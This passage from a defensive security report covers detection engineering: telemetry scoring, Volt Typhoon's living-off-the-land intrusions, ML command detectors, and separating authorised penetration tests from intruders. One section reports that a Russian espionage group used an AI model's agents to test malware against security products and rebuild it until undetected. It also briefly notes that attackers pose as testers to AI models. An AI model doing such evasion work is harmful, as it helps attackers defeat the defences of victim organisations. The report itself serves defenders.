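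A robustness score also doesn't show how many innocent people a rule will flag. The Center's latest work, *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), scores precision separately from robustness. Precision is how well a signal separates malicious from harmless activity. The paper also counts how many known ways of performing a technique a set of rules can detect. If there are eight ways to create a scheduled task and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8, even though a simpler chart might colour the whole technique green.

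The precision scores come from a standard dictionary of log sources and fields, which makes them quick to calculate. But the dictionary can't include the base rate of attacks on a particular network. A company that has a penetration test every month will get a different mix of alerts than one that never hires testers, even if both use the same rule.

### GTG-20006 and the falling cost of evasion

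Bianco's argument depended on how much work a detection creates for the attacker. Some of that work is now much easier to automate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that the company calls GTG-20006 and connects to the group Midnight Blizzard. The operators used Anthropic's AI model Claude throughout, including to maintain their malware.

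AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was undetected. The finished malware then went onto disposable servers for use against victims. The human operators mainly adjusted the instructions that drove these workflows. Some of the group's programs also froze security updates on the victim's computer, so even a new signature that matched the malware might never reach it.

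In the Pyramid of Pain, this kind of rework belongs to the level of network and host artefacts. It used to take a skilled person's time. GTG-20006 used software to do it, so working around a fixed signature probably took the group much less effort than Bianco would have expected in 2013.

It is unclear how much less, because Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many the agents made or which products they evaded. It says that capable attackers can, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can write them. The case is good evidence that attackers have automated the cycle, but weaker evidence that they are outpacing defenders.

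Behavioural rules should be harder to evade, since rebuilding a credential stealer doesn't remove its need to open LSASS. But an agent that can test malware against a security product can also look for versions that avoid the product's behavioural rules. An attacker can also choose a different technique. GTG-20006 stole passwords from web browsers and tricked people into approving logins to their cloud email accounts. Neither method requires reading LSASS, so even a perfect LSASS rule would have missed both.

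### Ambiguous techniques

A robust rule can show that somebody used a technique, but the defender still needs to know why. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, define an ambiguous technique as one whose observable characteristics aren't enough to determine intent. For example, an intruder may look up a computer's network settings to plan the next move, while a support technician may look them up because the internet is down. They propose adding context, which they divide into three levels.

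Peripheral-level context comes from outside the network, mostly from reports about which groups are attacking which industries and how. It is most useful before a break-in, when an attacker is still gathering information and the defender has little other evidence. For example, a bank might learn that a group is scanning other banks for a particular flaw and check its own systems for that flaw before the group does.

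Chain-level context consists of other techniques used before, after or alongside the suspicious one. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* uses the example of packing files into an archive. Employees do this routinely, but in the breaches the researchers mapped, attackers often sent data out of the network immediately afterwards. Most of the Center's rules of this type link only two techniques, because each additional requirement gives a real attack another way to evade the rule.

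The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Chaining Analytics* describes two ways to write a rule that looks for several actions together. Direct correlation requires every action on a list, which suits a known attacker whose steps depend on each other. Loose correlation requires a minimum number of different alerts from the same computer, such as two out of three, in any order. Repeated alerts from one rule count only once, so a harmless program doesn't reach the threshold just by repeating itself. The Center generally prefers loose correlation to rules that enforce a strict order, which it considers too complex and resource-intensive for what they add.

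Technique-level context comes from details of the action itself. MITRE sorts these into who (the account and its privileges), what (the commands and other traces), when (the time and frequency) and where (the systems and connections involved). The access mask for LSASS belongs under "what". A login from an unfamiliar computer belongs under "where", and is informative only if the defender has a baseline of familiar computers.

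A five-stage flowchart helps defenders choose between the levels by considering whether the attacker is already inside, whether the tool was there beforehand, whether someone is using it in an unusual way, whether the access looks legitimate, and what the action leaves behind. The categories can be uncertain, as LSASS access shows. The general flowchart lists it as an example of indistinguishable use, while the Center's detailed LSASS analysis identifies a distinguishing trace in the access mask. They can both be right, because a defender who also records the mask has more evidence than one who records only that a program opened LSASS.

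The flowchart has a more serious problem with penetration testers. It gives Mimikatz as an example of a tool that an adversary brings and uses in a way that clearly indicates malicious intent, but testers also bring Mimikatz and run it in the same way. MITRE divides activity into malicious and benign by intent, and an authorised attack doesn't fit neatly into either category. The tester means no harm, but each action is one that the rules for malicious activity should catch.

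### Minimum telemetry and the confidence score

Defenders can only use context that has been recorded, and storing every log is expensive. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, February 2026) extended the project to help defenders decide what to collect. It defines the minimum telemetry for a technique as the smallest useful set of log sources and fields.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* describes how to find that set. A defender lists the technique's malicious and legitimate uses, researches how people carry it out, and identifies activity that separates the two uses. The defender then matches that activity to logs and removes any log that adds nothing important. Finally, the defender imitates the attack to check that the remaining logs are sufficient. This last step can show whether the logs capture the technique, but not whether they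 separate a tester from an intruder, because the imitation is itself an authorised test.

When several logs would do, a confidence score ranks them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* adds up six ratings:

confidence = fidelity + noise + timeliness + context + coverage + robustness

Fidelity is how detailed the log is, rated from 1 to 4. The other five ratings run from 1 to 5. A higher noise rating means fewer events to sort through, and a higher timeliness rating means a shorter delay. Context is how much the log helps to explain an action, coverage is the share of known variants it can record, and robustness is how hard its traces are to avoid. Context, coverage and robustness are averaged over the techniques for which the log provides evidence. Cost is optional and not included in the total, which can range from 6 to 29.

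Suppose a log gets 3 for fidelity, 2 for noise and 4 for timeliness, and averages 3.5 for context, 4 for coverage and 2.5 for robustness. Its total score is 19. This score isn't a probability, so 19 out of 29 doesn't mean that 19 in every 29 alerts are real, or that the log would record two thirds of attacks.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Penetration Testing Tools* scores data sources for detecting dual-use security tools, and its general advice is to detect "the behavior, not the tool". Full telemetry from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records process activity on each computer and can block it, scored highest, at 27.6. Sysmon's records of access to LSASS scored 25.8, as did PowerShell script logging and several specialised EDR records. EDR and Sysmon did about equally well, and both did much better than ordinary Windows logs. Network and cloud records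 scored lower still.

That ranking is plausible, but the exact numbers are hard to trust. A score of 27.6 is only 1.4 points below the maximum, so full EDR telemetry must have received at least 4 out of 5 for noise. But the scoring guide gives only 2 to unfiltered records of programs starting, which are a central part of EDR telemetry. The guide also uses LSASS access as an example of an almost always abnormal event that deserves a 5, although Red Canary notes that antivirus and password-checking software read LSASS for legitimate reasons.

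The eight techniques that the Center lists for penetration-testing tools include PowerShell, file transfers and disguised files, but not credential theft from LSASS, yet LSASS records still scored well. The averaging method may help to explain this. A log gets no penalty for a technique on which it provides no evidence, so a narrow log can outrank one that covers many techniques moderately well. This works for choosing a specialised log, but it makes the total score a poor guide to how much of an intrusion the log would reveal.

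A language model did the large-scale scoring. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Automation Overview*, the researchers gave the model the techniques, the log sources and the scoring guide, and corrected its interpretation before the final run. The model received no special training and was supposed to use only the material supplied. This makes the process repeatable, but if the model misread the guide, the error could affect scores throughout the table.

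Cunningham and Feffer say that seven participating organisations, including Citigroup, HCA Healthcare, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, tested and validated the scoring. Their validation carries some weight because these organisations run detection systems every day. But the announcement gives no false-positive rates, no count of missed attacks and no comparison with a simpler method. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also sell EDR products, the category that came first. Cunningham and Feffer ask defenders to try the method and report how their false positives, missed detections and workload change, so the most important results were not yet available.

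### One Impacket command, three users

Impacket is a free collection of Python code for working with network protocols, especially those that Windows uses. Administrators, penetration testers and intruders all use it. ITPro Today's *Legitimate Security Tool Used Against Ukrainian Power Grid, Now Top Global Threat* reports that the Russian group Sandworm used it in a 2022 attack on a Ukrainian energy provider. At the time, Impacket was also the most common threat among Red Canary's customers, and Red Canary still included it in its threat profiles in July 2026.

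Impacket's atexec script runs a command on a remote Windows machine. It logs in over the network with a password or a password hash and creates a scheduled task containing the command. Windows runs the task and saves the output, and the script then deletes the task and retrieves the output. A rule that monitors the registry entries for scheduled tasks can detect this even if the operator renames or rewrites the script. The rule will also match software updates and backup programs that create tasks, so the defender needs context to distinguish them from misuse.

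In a hypothetical case, an electricity company gets the same alert from one of its file servers on three different days. Each time, somebody has used Impacket to list the server's administrators. The first user is the company's own administrator, the second is a tester with a contract, and the third is an intruder with a stolen password. A defender might find this:

| Context | Administrator | Tester | Intruder |
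|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral: reports of attacks on energy companies | Impacket is a known threat to the industry | The same | The same |
| Technique: account and source computer | Usual account, from the management server | Technician's account, from an office laptop | Technician's account, from an office laptop |
| Technique: time | During weekly maintenance | Late evening | Late evening |
| Chain: before the command | Nothing unusual | Network scan, then a read of LSASS | Network scan, then a read of LSASS |
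| Chain: after the command | The same check on other servers | Proof of access for the report | Theft of a customer database |

The reports about Sandworm give the company a good reason to monitor Impacket, and they can raise the prior odds of an attack in Bayes' theorem. But they apply equally to all three cases, so they don't help to decide who sent this particular command. This is consistent with MITRE's guidance, which mainly intends peripheral context for the period before a break-in.

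Technique-level context is much better at clearing the administrator. The account, source and time all match the normal pattern, so an analyst could close the alert in a minute. Lauren Podber of Red Canary similarly suggests in ITPro Today's article that defenders check whether the user normally has a reason to use the tool and whether the use matches past use. How well this protects administrators depends on the record of their habits. An administrator who has to fix a failed server from home at midnight may look like an intruder. A patient intruder can also match the pattern by taking over the administrator's computer and working during maintenance hours.

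Chain-level context should add the scan and the LSASS access, but those happened on the office laptop, while the scheduled task appeared on the file server. A loose rule that requires two different alerts on the same computer would count two on the laptop and one on the server, so it could raise an alert about the laptop without connecting it to the server. Counting alerts by user might not connect them either, since the tester and the intruder may both have started with an ordinary employee's account and switched to the technician's after reading LSASS. The defender has to use the source address of the remote login to link the activity on the two computers.

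Once the defender has done that, the administrator is easy to rule out, but the tester and the intruder still look alike. Both scanned the network, stole a credential and used it on another machine at an odd hour. More detailed telemetry might not reveal a difference, because a good tester copies the intruder's methods. They clearly diverge when the intruder takes the database, but by then the company has lost its data. Even that difference can mislead, because some red-team exercises simulate a theft to see whether anyone notices.

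Podber says that authorised use of tools like Impacket can be "virtually indistinguishable" from an attack, and she advises treating unconfirmed testing as malicious. Red Canary takes much the same approach to LSASS tools. In an analysis last updated in 2023, it estimated that sanctioned tests might trigger as much as a quarter of its detections, and it raised the alerts regardless of intent. A legitimate tester could have an account blocked and lose an afternoon's work, but a delayed response to a real intruder could do the company far more harm. The defender can avoid having to choose between these risks if someone can quickly confirm that the technician's account, the laptop and the file server belong to an agreed test. MITRE's "who" category can include that information, but the company has to supply it from its own records of authorisation.

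## Volt Typhoon: finding intruders who use built-in administration tools

An intruder who uses Impacket has to bring it, which gives the defender something to look for. But Windows already includes programs that run commands on other machines, copy databases and search logs. An intruder with an administrator's password can carry out most of an attack with those programs, a technique called living off the land. Its well-documented users include Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American infrastructure companies and stayed in their networks for years.

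### What Volt Typhoon did

In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries described Volt Typhoon in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. Some victims were small companies with limited security that provided critical services to larger organisations or important locations. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt such services in a crisis or war. In one confirmed case, it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies also found signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

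Volt Typhoon usually got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or VPN appliance (the gateway that lets staff connect from outside). It then obtained an administrator's credentials, connected through the victim's VPN like a remote employee, and used Windows Remote Desktop to reach a domain controller, the server that stores the usernames and hashed passwords of every account on the network in a file called NTDS.dit. Windows locks this file while the server is running, so the intruders made a snapshot of the disk with one built-in program, vssadmin, and copied the file from the snapshot with another, ntdsutil. They then probably cracked the hashes on their own computers.

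After that they did very little. On one network they probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years, which would have kept their stolen passwords up to date. They deleted selected logs. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so they wouldn't trigger alerts.

Indicator lists are little use here, because the hash of vssadmin belongs to a genuine Microsoft program. But CISA and its partners also saw the group use Mimikatz and a free program for relaying connections, disguised under ordinary-looking file names. A defender with a good list had some chance of catching those.

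Internet addresses were little help either, because the group connected through hacked home and office routers. NCSC-UK's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) warns that fixed blocklists lose value when one group can attack from many such networks, each with potentially hundreds of thousands of devices. Volt Typhoon's latest network is even harder to list. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026), the group sets up a temporary chain of hacked devices and soon dismantles it. The last device is in the United States, so the traffic doesn't look foreign. Each session usually targets between one and five victims, so blocking an address after an attack protects almost nobody else.

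Researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen found this network, known as Silent Train, by its behaviour. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that they eventually noticed a network pattern that repeated reliably enough for them to write a signature for it. Their monitoring has led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years. But Lumen can watch traffic on the internet's backbone, while a water company sees only the last device in the chain, so it has to find the intruder from inside its own network.

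According to a press report on SoylentNews, the industrial-security company Dragos found that a group closely linked to Volt Typhoon kept breaking into US electric, oil and gas companies in 2025. Other hackers also "live off the land", meaning they use administration tools already built into their victims' systems. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* covers an October 2026 warning about a Chinese company whose clients do this.

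### The 2024 guidance

In 2024, CISA and its partners published a companion guide on detection, *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL*. They don't appear to have replaced it, since NCSC-NZ's web page *Identifying and mitigating Living Off the Land (LOTL) techniques* still offered the same document in June 2026.

The guide first recommends turning on detailed logging, including the full text of commands, because default settings don't record everything. It also tells defenders to send copies of the logs to a central store where nobody can change them, since intruders like Volt Typhoon delete the originals. A central store can also keep a longer history, which matters when an intrusion lasts for years. Detailed logging can be expensive because some vendors charge extra for it.

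Defenders can then use the logs to build a baseline, a record of what is normal for a user, machine or network. For an administrator, CISA recommends recording the usual tools, commands, working hours and machines. Automated accounts should be easier to describe, because a backup program tends to do the same job at the same time every night. Familiar programs may also be suspicious if they run in an unfamiliar order or at an odd time of day.

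Software can compare new activity with the baseline and raise an alert when the two differ. The comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same command. For example, ntdsutil accepts "ac i ntds" as a short form of "activate instance ntds", so a rule that matches only the long form would miss the short one.

The agencies also advise companies to narrow what counts as normal. A company can choose a small set of administration tools, give administrators dedicated workstations, and allow the most powerful accounts to log in only to domain controllers. If one of those accounts logs in anywhere else, the company can treat the login as suspicious without any statistical analysis. This may be the most useful advice in the guide, because it still works when a company has poor records of past activity.

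The evidence for the guidance comes partly from CISA's own red teams, which often live off the land and are rarely detected. In many of these tests, the organisation had no baseline of normal activity. That is good evidence that intruders benefit when there is no baseline, but it doesn't show how many of them a baseline would catch. CISA and its partners say that no solution is foolproof and that even well-run organisations find detection hard.

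The NCSC's 2026 advisory also recommends a baseline of normal VPN connections, including whether any should come from consumer broadband, because an intruder's traffic may come through a hacked home router. Staff who work from home also connect from consumer broadband, so the check is most useful for accounts that should connect only from an office or a supplier's network.

### Scoring one administrator's logins

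A simple way to score departures from a baseline is to add up how rare each feature of an event is. In an invented example, a water company records 497 logins by one administrator over three months. Of these, 474 came from the administrator's own workstation, 23 from a spare one and none from any other machine. The counts by time of day happen to be the same, with 474 logins in working hours, 23 in the evening and none at night.

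The company adds one to every count, so that something it has never seen is rare but not impossible. The counts become 475, 24 and 1 out of 500, or 95%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The score for a login is:

score = −log₁₀ P(machine) − log₁₀ P(time of day)

A feature gets one extra point each time it becomes ten times rarer.

| Login | Points for machine | Points for time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own workstation, 11:00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
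| Own workstation, 20:00 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Spare workstation, 20:00 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Laptop in the accounts department, 11:00 | 2.70 | 0.02 | 2.72 |
| Own workstation, 02:00 | 0.02 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Laptop in the accounts department, 02:00 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 5.40 |

Suppose the company raises an alert for any score above 2.5. An intruder has stolen the administrator's password and uses it from the accounts laptop at 11:00. The time is normal, but the unusual machine alone triggers the alert. An intruder who keeps office hours, as Volt Typhoon may have done, therefore also has to work from a machine the administrator normally uses. If he takes over the administrator's own workstation, the score drops to 0.04 and this baseline can't detect him. The company would have to score other features too, such as the commands he runs.

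The threshold also flags the administrator using the spare workstation in the evening. If machine and time are independent, that should happen about once in three months. This is tolerable for one account, but a company with 300 similar accounts would get more than three such false alarms a day. The independence assumption may also be wrong. If the administrator normally uses the spare workstation for evening work, the combination is less surprising and a score of 2.64 is too high.

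A high score means that a login is unusual for this account, not that an attack is likely.

### Remote administration software

Intruders also use remote administration products such as AnyDesk and ScreenConnect. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has seen some intruders bring many of these products and try them one by one until one gets through. Intruders often use a product that the victim or its IT supplier already trusts. Cisco Talos gives no figures for how common this is.

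CISA suggests that a company choose one remote access product and one backup, so that any other product stands out. This should work well against intruders who try one product after another. The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT Exploits Sitecore Zero-Day in Attacks on American Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a suspected Chinese group that used the remote access program DWAgent against North American infrastructure organisations. CISA's approach could also have exposed this group, except at victims that already used DWAgent.

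When the intruder uses the approved product, the defender has to look at where it is running and who is connecting. If support staff use AnyDesk only on office desktops, a copy on a domain controller departs from the baseline, even though the file is genuine. So does a copy on an ordinary desktop that is controlled by someone outside the support team. An outside contractor who services a pump with a different product will set off an alert or find the program blocked, so the company needs a quick way to approve exceptions.

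Volt Typhoon has found a way around these checks by using Silent Train to attack the systems that companies use to manage their computers, including N-able's N-central. An intruder who controls the management server can send commands through the approved product, from the expected machine, to computers that the server manages every day. The intruder doesn't need to move step by step through the network and leave traces along the way. Help Net Security reports that the intruders abused built-in features for controlling computers and transferring files, and in several cases erased or altered logs.

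Comparing connections with a baseline would probably show nothing wrong. The defender could still compare the commands run on the server with the work staff had planned, but only if a copy of the logs is stored where the intruder can't reach it.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Nobody can list every normal command in a large company, so researchers train models to recognise suspicious ones. Some models examine chains in which one program starts another. For example, Word rarely starts PowerShell for a legitimate purpose. NoDoze, a research system from 2019, scored the chain of events behind each alert by how rare those events had been in the past, so that analysts could review the most unusual alerts first.

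Others analyse the text of the commands. Ongun and colleagues (2021) used active learning, in which the model selects the most useful examples for an analyst to label. This reduces the labelling work, but Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SENTINEL* that the method becomes less reliable when attackers disguise their commands.

SENTINEL combines four ways of judging a Windows command. A language model called BERT interprets the command's meaning. Another component reads it character by character, which helps when an attacker has scrambled the words. A third compares up to five commands from the same hour, because looking up a username and copying a password database are more suspicious together than apart. The last component flags commands unlike the harmless ones in the training data.

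The dataset had 7,049 commands, of which 436 were malicious. For a separate test, Shoeb and colleagues took 50 Volt Typhoon commands from reports by Microsoft and the US agencies, and 50 harmless commands that used the same Windows programs. They kept all the Volt Typhoon commands out of the training data. SENTINEL caught 47 of the 50 malicious commands and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. BERT alone caught only 29, though it was 99.29% accurate on the ordinary validation data.

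LOLWTC, an earlier detector, scored 93.83% on the validation data but 52% on the Volt Typhoon test, barely better than guessing. Malicious commands were so rare in the validation data that a program could have scored about 94% on it by calling everything harmless, which helps explain the gap.

SENTINEL also detected 81.8% of malicious commands in the validation data with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but that rate represents a single false alarm among only about 990 harmless commands. In the Volt Typhoon test, presumably at a less strict setting, the false-positive rate was 10%. This rate is more relevant to a team of administrators, who would trigger about 50 false alerts a day if they ran 500 harmless commands like those in the test. But the test included only 50 harmless commands, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

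The one-hour window can connect the commands used in a single theft, but not two thefts from the same victim nine months apart, so it is poorly suited to a group as patient as Volt Typhoon.

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger system at Google, which ran in production across tens of thousands of machines. Deliberately loose rules first select anything that might be an attack, and a trained classifier then removes most of the false alarms. A language model wrote the initial training examples, and analysts' decisions on real alerts provide more.

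The main example is a reverse shell, a command that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker and hand over control. Some harmless commands look almost the same but only check whether a network port is open. Making a detection rule strict enough to ignore those commands can also make it miss other kinds of reverse shell. A classifier can learn the difference from many examples instead of depending on one string.

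The system reduces up to 250 billion events a day to a handful of cases for people to investigate. This saves a great deal of work, but it doesn't measure the share of attacks the system detects. The operators set the threshold according to how many cases their analysts can handle, and a stricter threshold always produces fewer cases, whether or not it misses attacks. Momeni and colleagues report that precision, the share of alerts that are real, generally improved over time as the analysts' decisions came in.

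They also found that simple models based on short fragments of text could work as well as more complex ones. This seems to contradict Shoeb and colleagues, whose simplest text model was right on only 66% of disguised commands, compared with 91.2% for SENTINEL. Both results could be correct, because simple models may be good enough until somebody deliberately disguises a command. A company facing Volt Typhoon has to expect disguised commands.

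### Old intruders, rare work and testers

A baseline treats whatever happened during the recording period as normal. Since Volt Typhoon had been in some networks for years, a company that started recording in 2024 could have recorded the intruder too. Suppose one of the 497 logins in the example came from an intruder using the accounts laptop. The estimated probability of a login from an unusual machine then rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the next such login at 11:00 scores 2.42 instead of 2.72, which is too low to trigger the alert.

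Learned detectors can have the same problem if their harmless examples come from a company's own logs. The best remedy is to check the baseline against what people are supposed to do. Someone who knows the administrator's job would notice that a laptop from the accounts department doesn't belong on the list. But CISA and its partners often find that security teams work separately from the IT staff who would know this. A fixed rule about which workstations administrators may use avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on past behaviour.

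Legitimate but rare work is harder to deal with. In the table, an administrator who logs in at 02:00 to repair a failed server gets the same score as the intruder on the accounts laptop. Ntdsutil has legitimate uses in disaster recovery, which most companies rarely do. Automatically locking the account could lock out the only engineer on duty during an outage, so the water company should probably call the account's owner first, unless it has stronger evidence, such as a copy of NTDS.dit leaving the network.

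Hired testers depart from the baseline just as intruders do, and learned detectors may be even more likely to flag them. Of SENTINEL's 436 malicious examples, 134 came from red-team exercises, so its training data labelled some testers' activity as malicious. This is a sensible way to collect realistic attacks, but the resulting model can be expected to flag testers too.

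## Authorised penetration tests in companies and on shared clouds

Most detectors flag a hired tester as an intruder, but the company that hired the tester has a record of the agreed work. A defender who can check that record as soon as an alert fires can settle most cases in minutes. But some companies deliberately keep tests secret from their defenders, and a cloud provider usually never sees the agreement.

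### From the contract to the alert

Before a test begins, the testers and their client write down the rules of engagement. These make a general permission specific enough for a defender to check against a log. They include the systems in scope, the dates and hours of the test, the testers' IP addresses and accounts, the forbidden actions, and a contact on each side to phone if anything looks wrong.

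Suppose an insurance company hires a firm to test its claims website from 2 to 13 March, between 08:00 and 20:00. The testers may attack the website and the two servers behind it, from one internet address and with one test account. They must not overload the servers or copy real customer records, and they keep a log of everything they run. On the second day, the company receives an alert that somebody has read LSASS memory on a claims server.

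The defender compares the alert with the rules of engagement and then asks the lead tester about it, a check security teams often call deconfliction. It works best with a specific question, such as what the testers ran on the affected server between 14:00 and 14:20, which they can answer from their log. If asked only whether it is testing that week, the firm will say yes even if an intruder caused the alert. The defender should call the phone number in the rules of engagement, because an intruder can claim to be a tester, as attackers have done with AI models.

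| Alert | Rules of engagement | Testers' log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims server, 14:10, testers' address | Everything matches | Entry found | Authorised test |
| Payroll server, 15:30, testers' address | Server out of scope | Entry found | Testers have gone too far |
| Claims server, 14:40, unknown address | Wrong address | No entry | Intruder |
| Claims server, 16:00, testers' address | Everything matches | No entry | Intruder on the testers' machine, or a gap in the log |

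The last alert is the hardest to judge, because a defender who checked only the rules of engagement would dismiss it. Suppose that 99 in 100 alerts matching the rules come from the testers, and that the testers log 95% of their actions. An intruder's action will almost never be in the log, so a missing entry is about 20 times as likely if the action came from an intruder than if it came from a tester (1 ÷ 0.05). That raises the odds of an intruder from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. This is high enough for the testers to inspect their laptop immediately, but probably not for the insurer to take its website offline.

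### How many alerts turn out to be tests

After Red Canary alerts a customer to a threat, it asks how the customer responded. A customer that isn't going to fix the problem can answer that it accepts the risk, that the activity was authorised, that Red Canary made a mistake, or that the activity was a test. The last two answers let Red Canary distinguish its own mistakes from benign triggers, such as those at the supercomputing centre.

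Red Canary's *Adversary emulation and testing* (2024) reports that customers attributed nearly 6,000 threats in 2023 to testing, about 24% of those Red Canary had classed as malicious or suspicious. The true share is probably higher, since some customers don't confirm their tests. The percentage also depends on what counts as a threat. Digiworld's *Red Canary detects spike in cloud account compromises* (2024) gives a broader count of nearly 60,000 threats for Red Canary's report on the same year, of which tests would make up only about 10%. Red Canary hasn't updated this analysis since 2024.

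Companies also vary widely around the overall figure of 24%. Only 27% of customers ran any tests in 2023, but a dozen ran more than 100 each, and one of those ran more than 500. If the remaining 19,000 or so threats were spread equally across all customers, tests would account for a little over half of the threats at companies that tested, and none elsewhere. To estimate the prior odds of a test, a defender should therefore start with the company's own test calendar.

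The name of a tool does little to distinguish an authorised test from an attack. Customers tested with Impacket, Mimikatz and BloodHound (which maps the accounts and permissions on a Windows network), and the ranking of threats in tests closely followed the ranking in real incidents.

MITRE's product evaluations test how often detectors flag harmless activity by mistake. MITRE imitates known attackers on a test network and records what each vendor's product detects. In 2024 it evaluated 19 vendors against two ransomware strains and North Korean malware for Macs, according to CyberScoop. It also included harmless actions that the products were supposed to ignore, with 20 in the detection part of the evaluation and 30 in the blocking part, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024). Some of these actions used AppleScript, Apple's language for automating tasks, according to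 Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*.

William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Taken at face value, this means that an alert from one of those products lowered the probability that an attack was happening. For example, a product that flags 40% of attack steps and 60% of harmless actions has a likelihood ratio of 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The number of alerts also varied greatly between products. ThreatDown, one of the vendors, puts the average at more than 60,520 and its own total at 504.

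Zero false positives in 20 trials is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. A product that wrongly flags 10% of harmless actions would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of the 20 (0.9²⁰).

Like MITRE's telemetry checks, the evaluation can't show whether a product distinguishes testers from intruders, because the attacks were authorised tests. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that MITRE kept the false-positive trials in its next round, which also covered cloud systems.

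### Tests that the defenders don't know about

The insurer's defenders could check the alert because they knew about the test, but some European banks have to undergo tests that their defenders know nothing about. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates the groups most likely to attack that company. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which companies must do this and how each phase works. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework gives practical guidance, though the ECB (2025) notes that only DORA and the Commission's standards are legally binding.

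The ECB divides the participants into five teams. An intelligence provider researches likely attackers, and the red team imitates them. The blue team consists of the company's own defenders. A small control team inside the company manages the exercise, and test managers from the authority supervise it. Within the company, only the control team knows that a test is under way. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the ECB will require each bank to appoint a single point of contact for each test to keep it secret.

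The secrecy makes the result more realistic. Defenders who expected a red team might watch their screens more closely or dismiss odd events as part of the exercise. Either way, the bank would learn little about how they would handle a real intrusion.

Deconfliction therefore becomes the control team's job. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) makes this team responsible for keeping the test within the agreed scope and managing any escalation. The team must also arrange a way to find out what the blue team is doing.

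Suppose an analyst at a bank finds a stolen account in use on a payments server. She can't ask whether it is a test, so she responds as if it were real. The control team hears about her response and compares the activity with the red team's log. If the two match, the control team would normally let her continue, because her response is part of what the test measures. It might step in to prevent real harm, such as an unnecessary shutdown of the payments system. If they don't match, the bank probably has a real intruder, and the control team should halt the test so that the red team's activity doesn't confuse the investigation.

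This arrangement also has a security benefit, because an analyst who doesn't know about the test can't dismiss a real intruder as a tester. But the bank's staff may spend a weekend responding to attacks by contractors their own employer hired, and the control team has to stay reachable throughout the active phase, which lasts at least 12 weeks.

After the test, the defenders compare their records with the red team's. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks them to list what they detected at each step of the attack, find the relevant log entries and put both sides' actions on one timeline. Any red-team step they missed reveals a gap in the bank's defences. If they detected something that matches no red-team step, it could be a false positive or a real intruder. The defenders also report any tools that the red team left behind.

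The two sides then work through the attack together, a practice called purple teaming. The 2025 update to TIBER-EU made this compulsory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

### Exempting testers from alerts

A company that gets hundreds of alerts from a test it knows about may want to set its detection software to ignore the testers' machine until they finish, but this also hides any intruder who takes control of that machine. A tester's laptop is an attractive target because it may contain working passwords and notes on the client's weaknesses. Exempting a type of attack instead hides every intruder who uses that attack during the test.

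GuardDuty, the threat-detection service of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers write such exemptions, called suppression rules. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* gives the example of a company that runs a vulnerability scanner on one of its own cloud machines. Under the company's rule, GuardDuty archives an alert only if it is for port scanning and the machine was made from a particular image (a template for creating machines). The company can still get an alert if someone uses the same scanner to steal credentials.

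This rule is much safer than exempting the scanner from everything. But it covers every machine made from that image, so an intruder who can start another such machine can scan from it unnoticed. The rule also stays in force until somebody removes it.

GuardDuty doesn't send archived findings to the customer's other security tools, and it keeps them for only 90 days. A 12-week test lasts 84 days, so if an investigator waits a few weeks for the testers' final report, the earliest archived findings will have expired.

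AWS recommends writing narrow suppression rules, and only for false positives that have occurred repeatedly. The company should also monitor who changes its exemptions. Elastic's *AWS GuardDuty Detection Suppression* warns that an intruder with the right permissions can add an address to GuardDuty's trusted list, so that GuardDuty never flags traffic from that address.

Labelling the alerts is usually better than suppressing them. The insurer could mark every alert that matches its rules of engagement with the name and end date of the test. A defender could then compare a whole day's alerts with the testers' log at once. This takes more time than ignoring the alerts, but the insurer learns which of the testers' attacks it can detect. Stamus Networks' *Threats! What Threats?* argues that defenders should detect tests to show that they could detect real attacks, although Stamus sells a product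 for detecting them.

### What AWS customers may test

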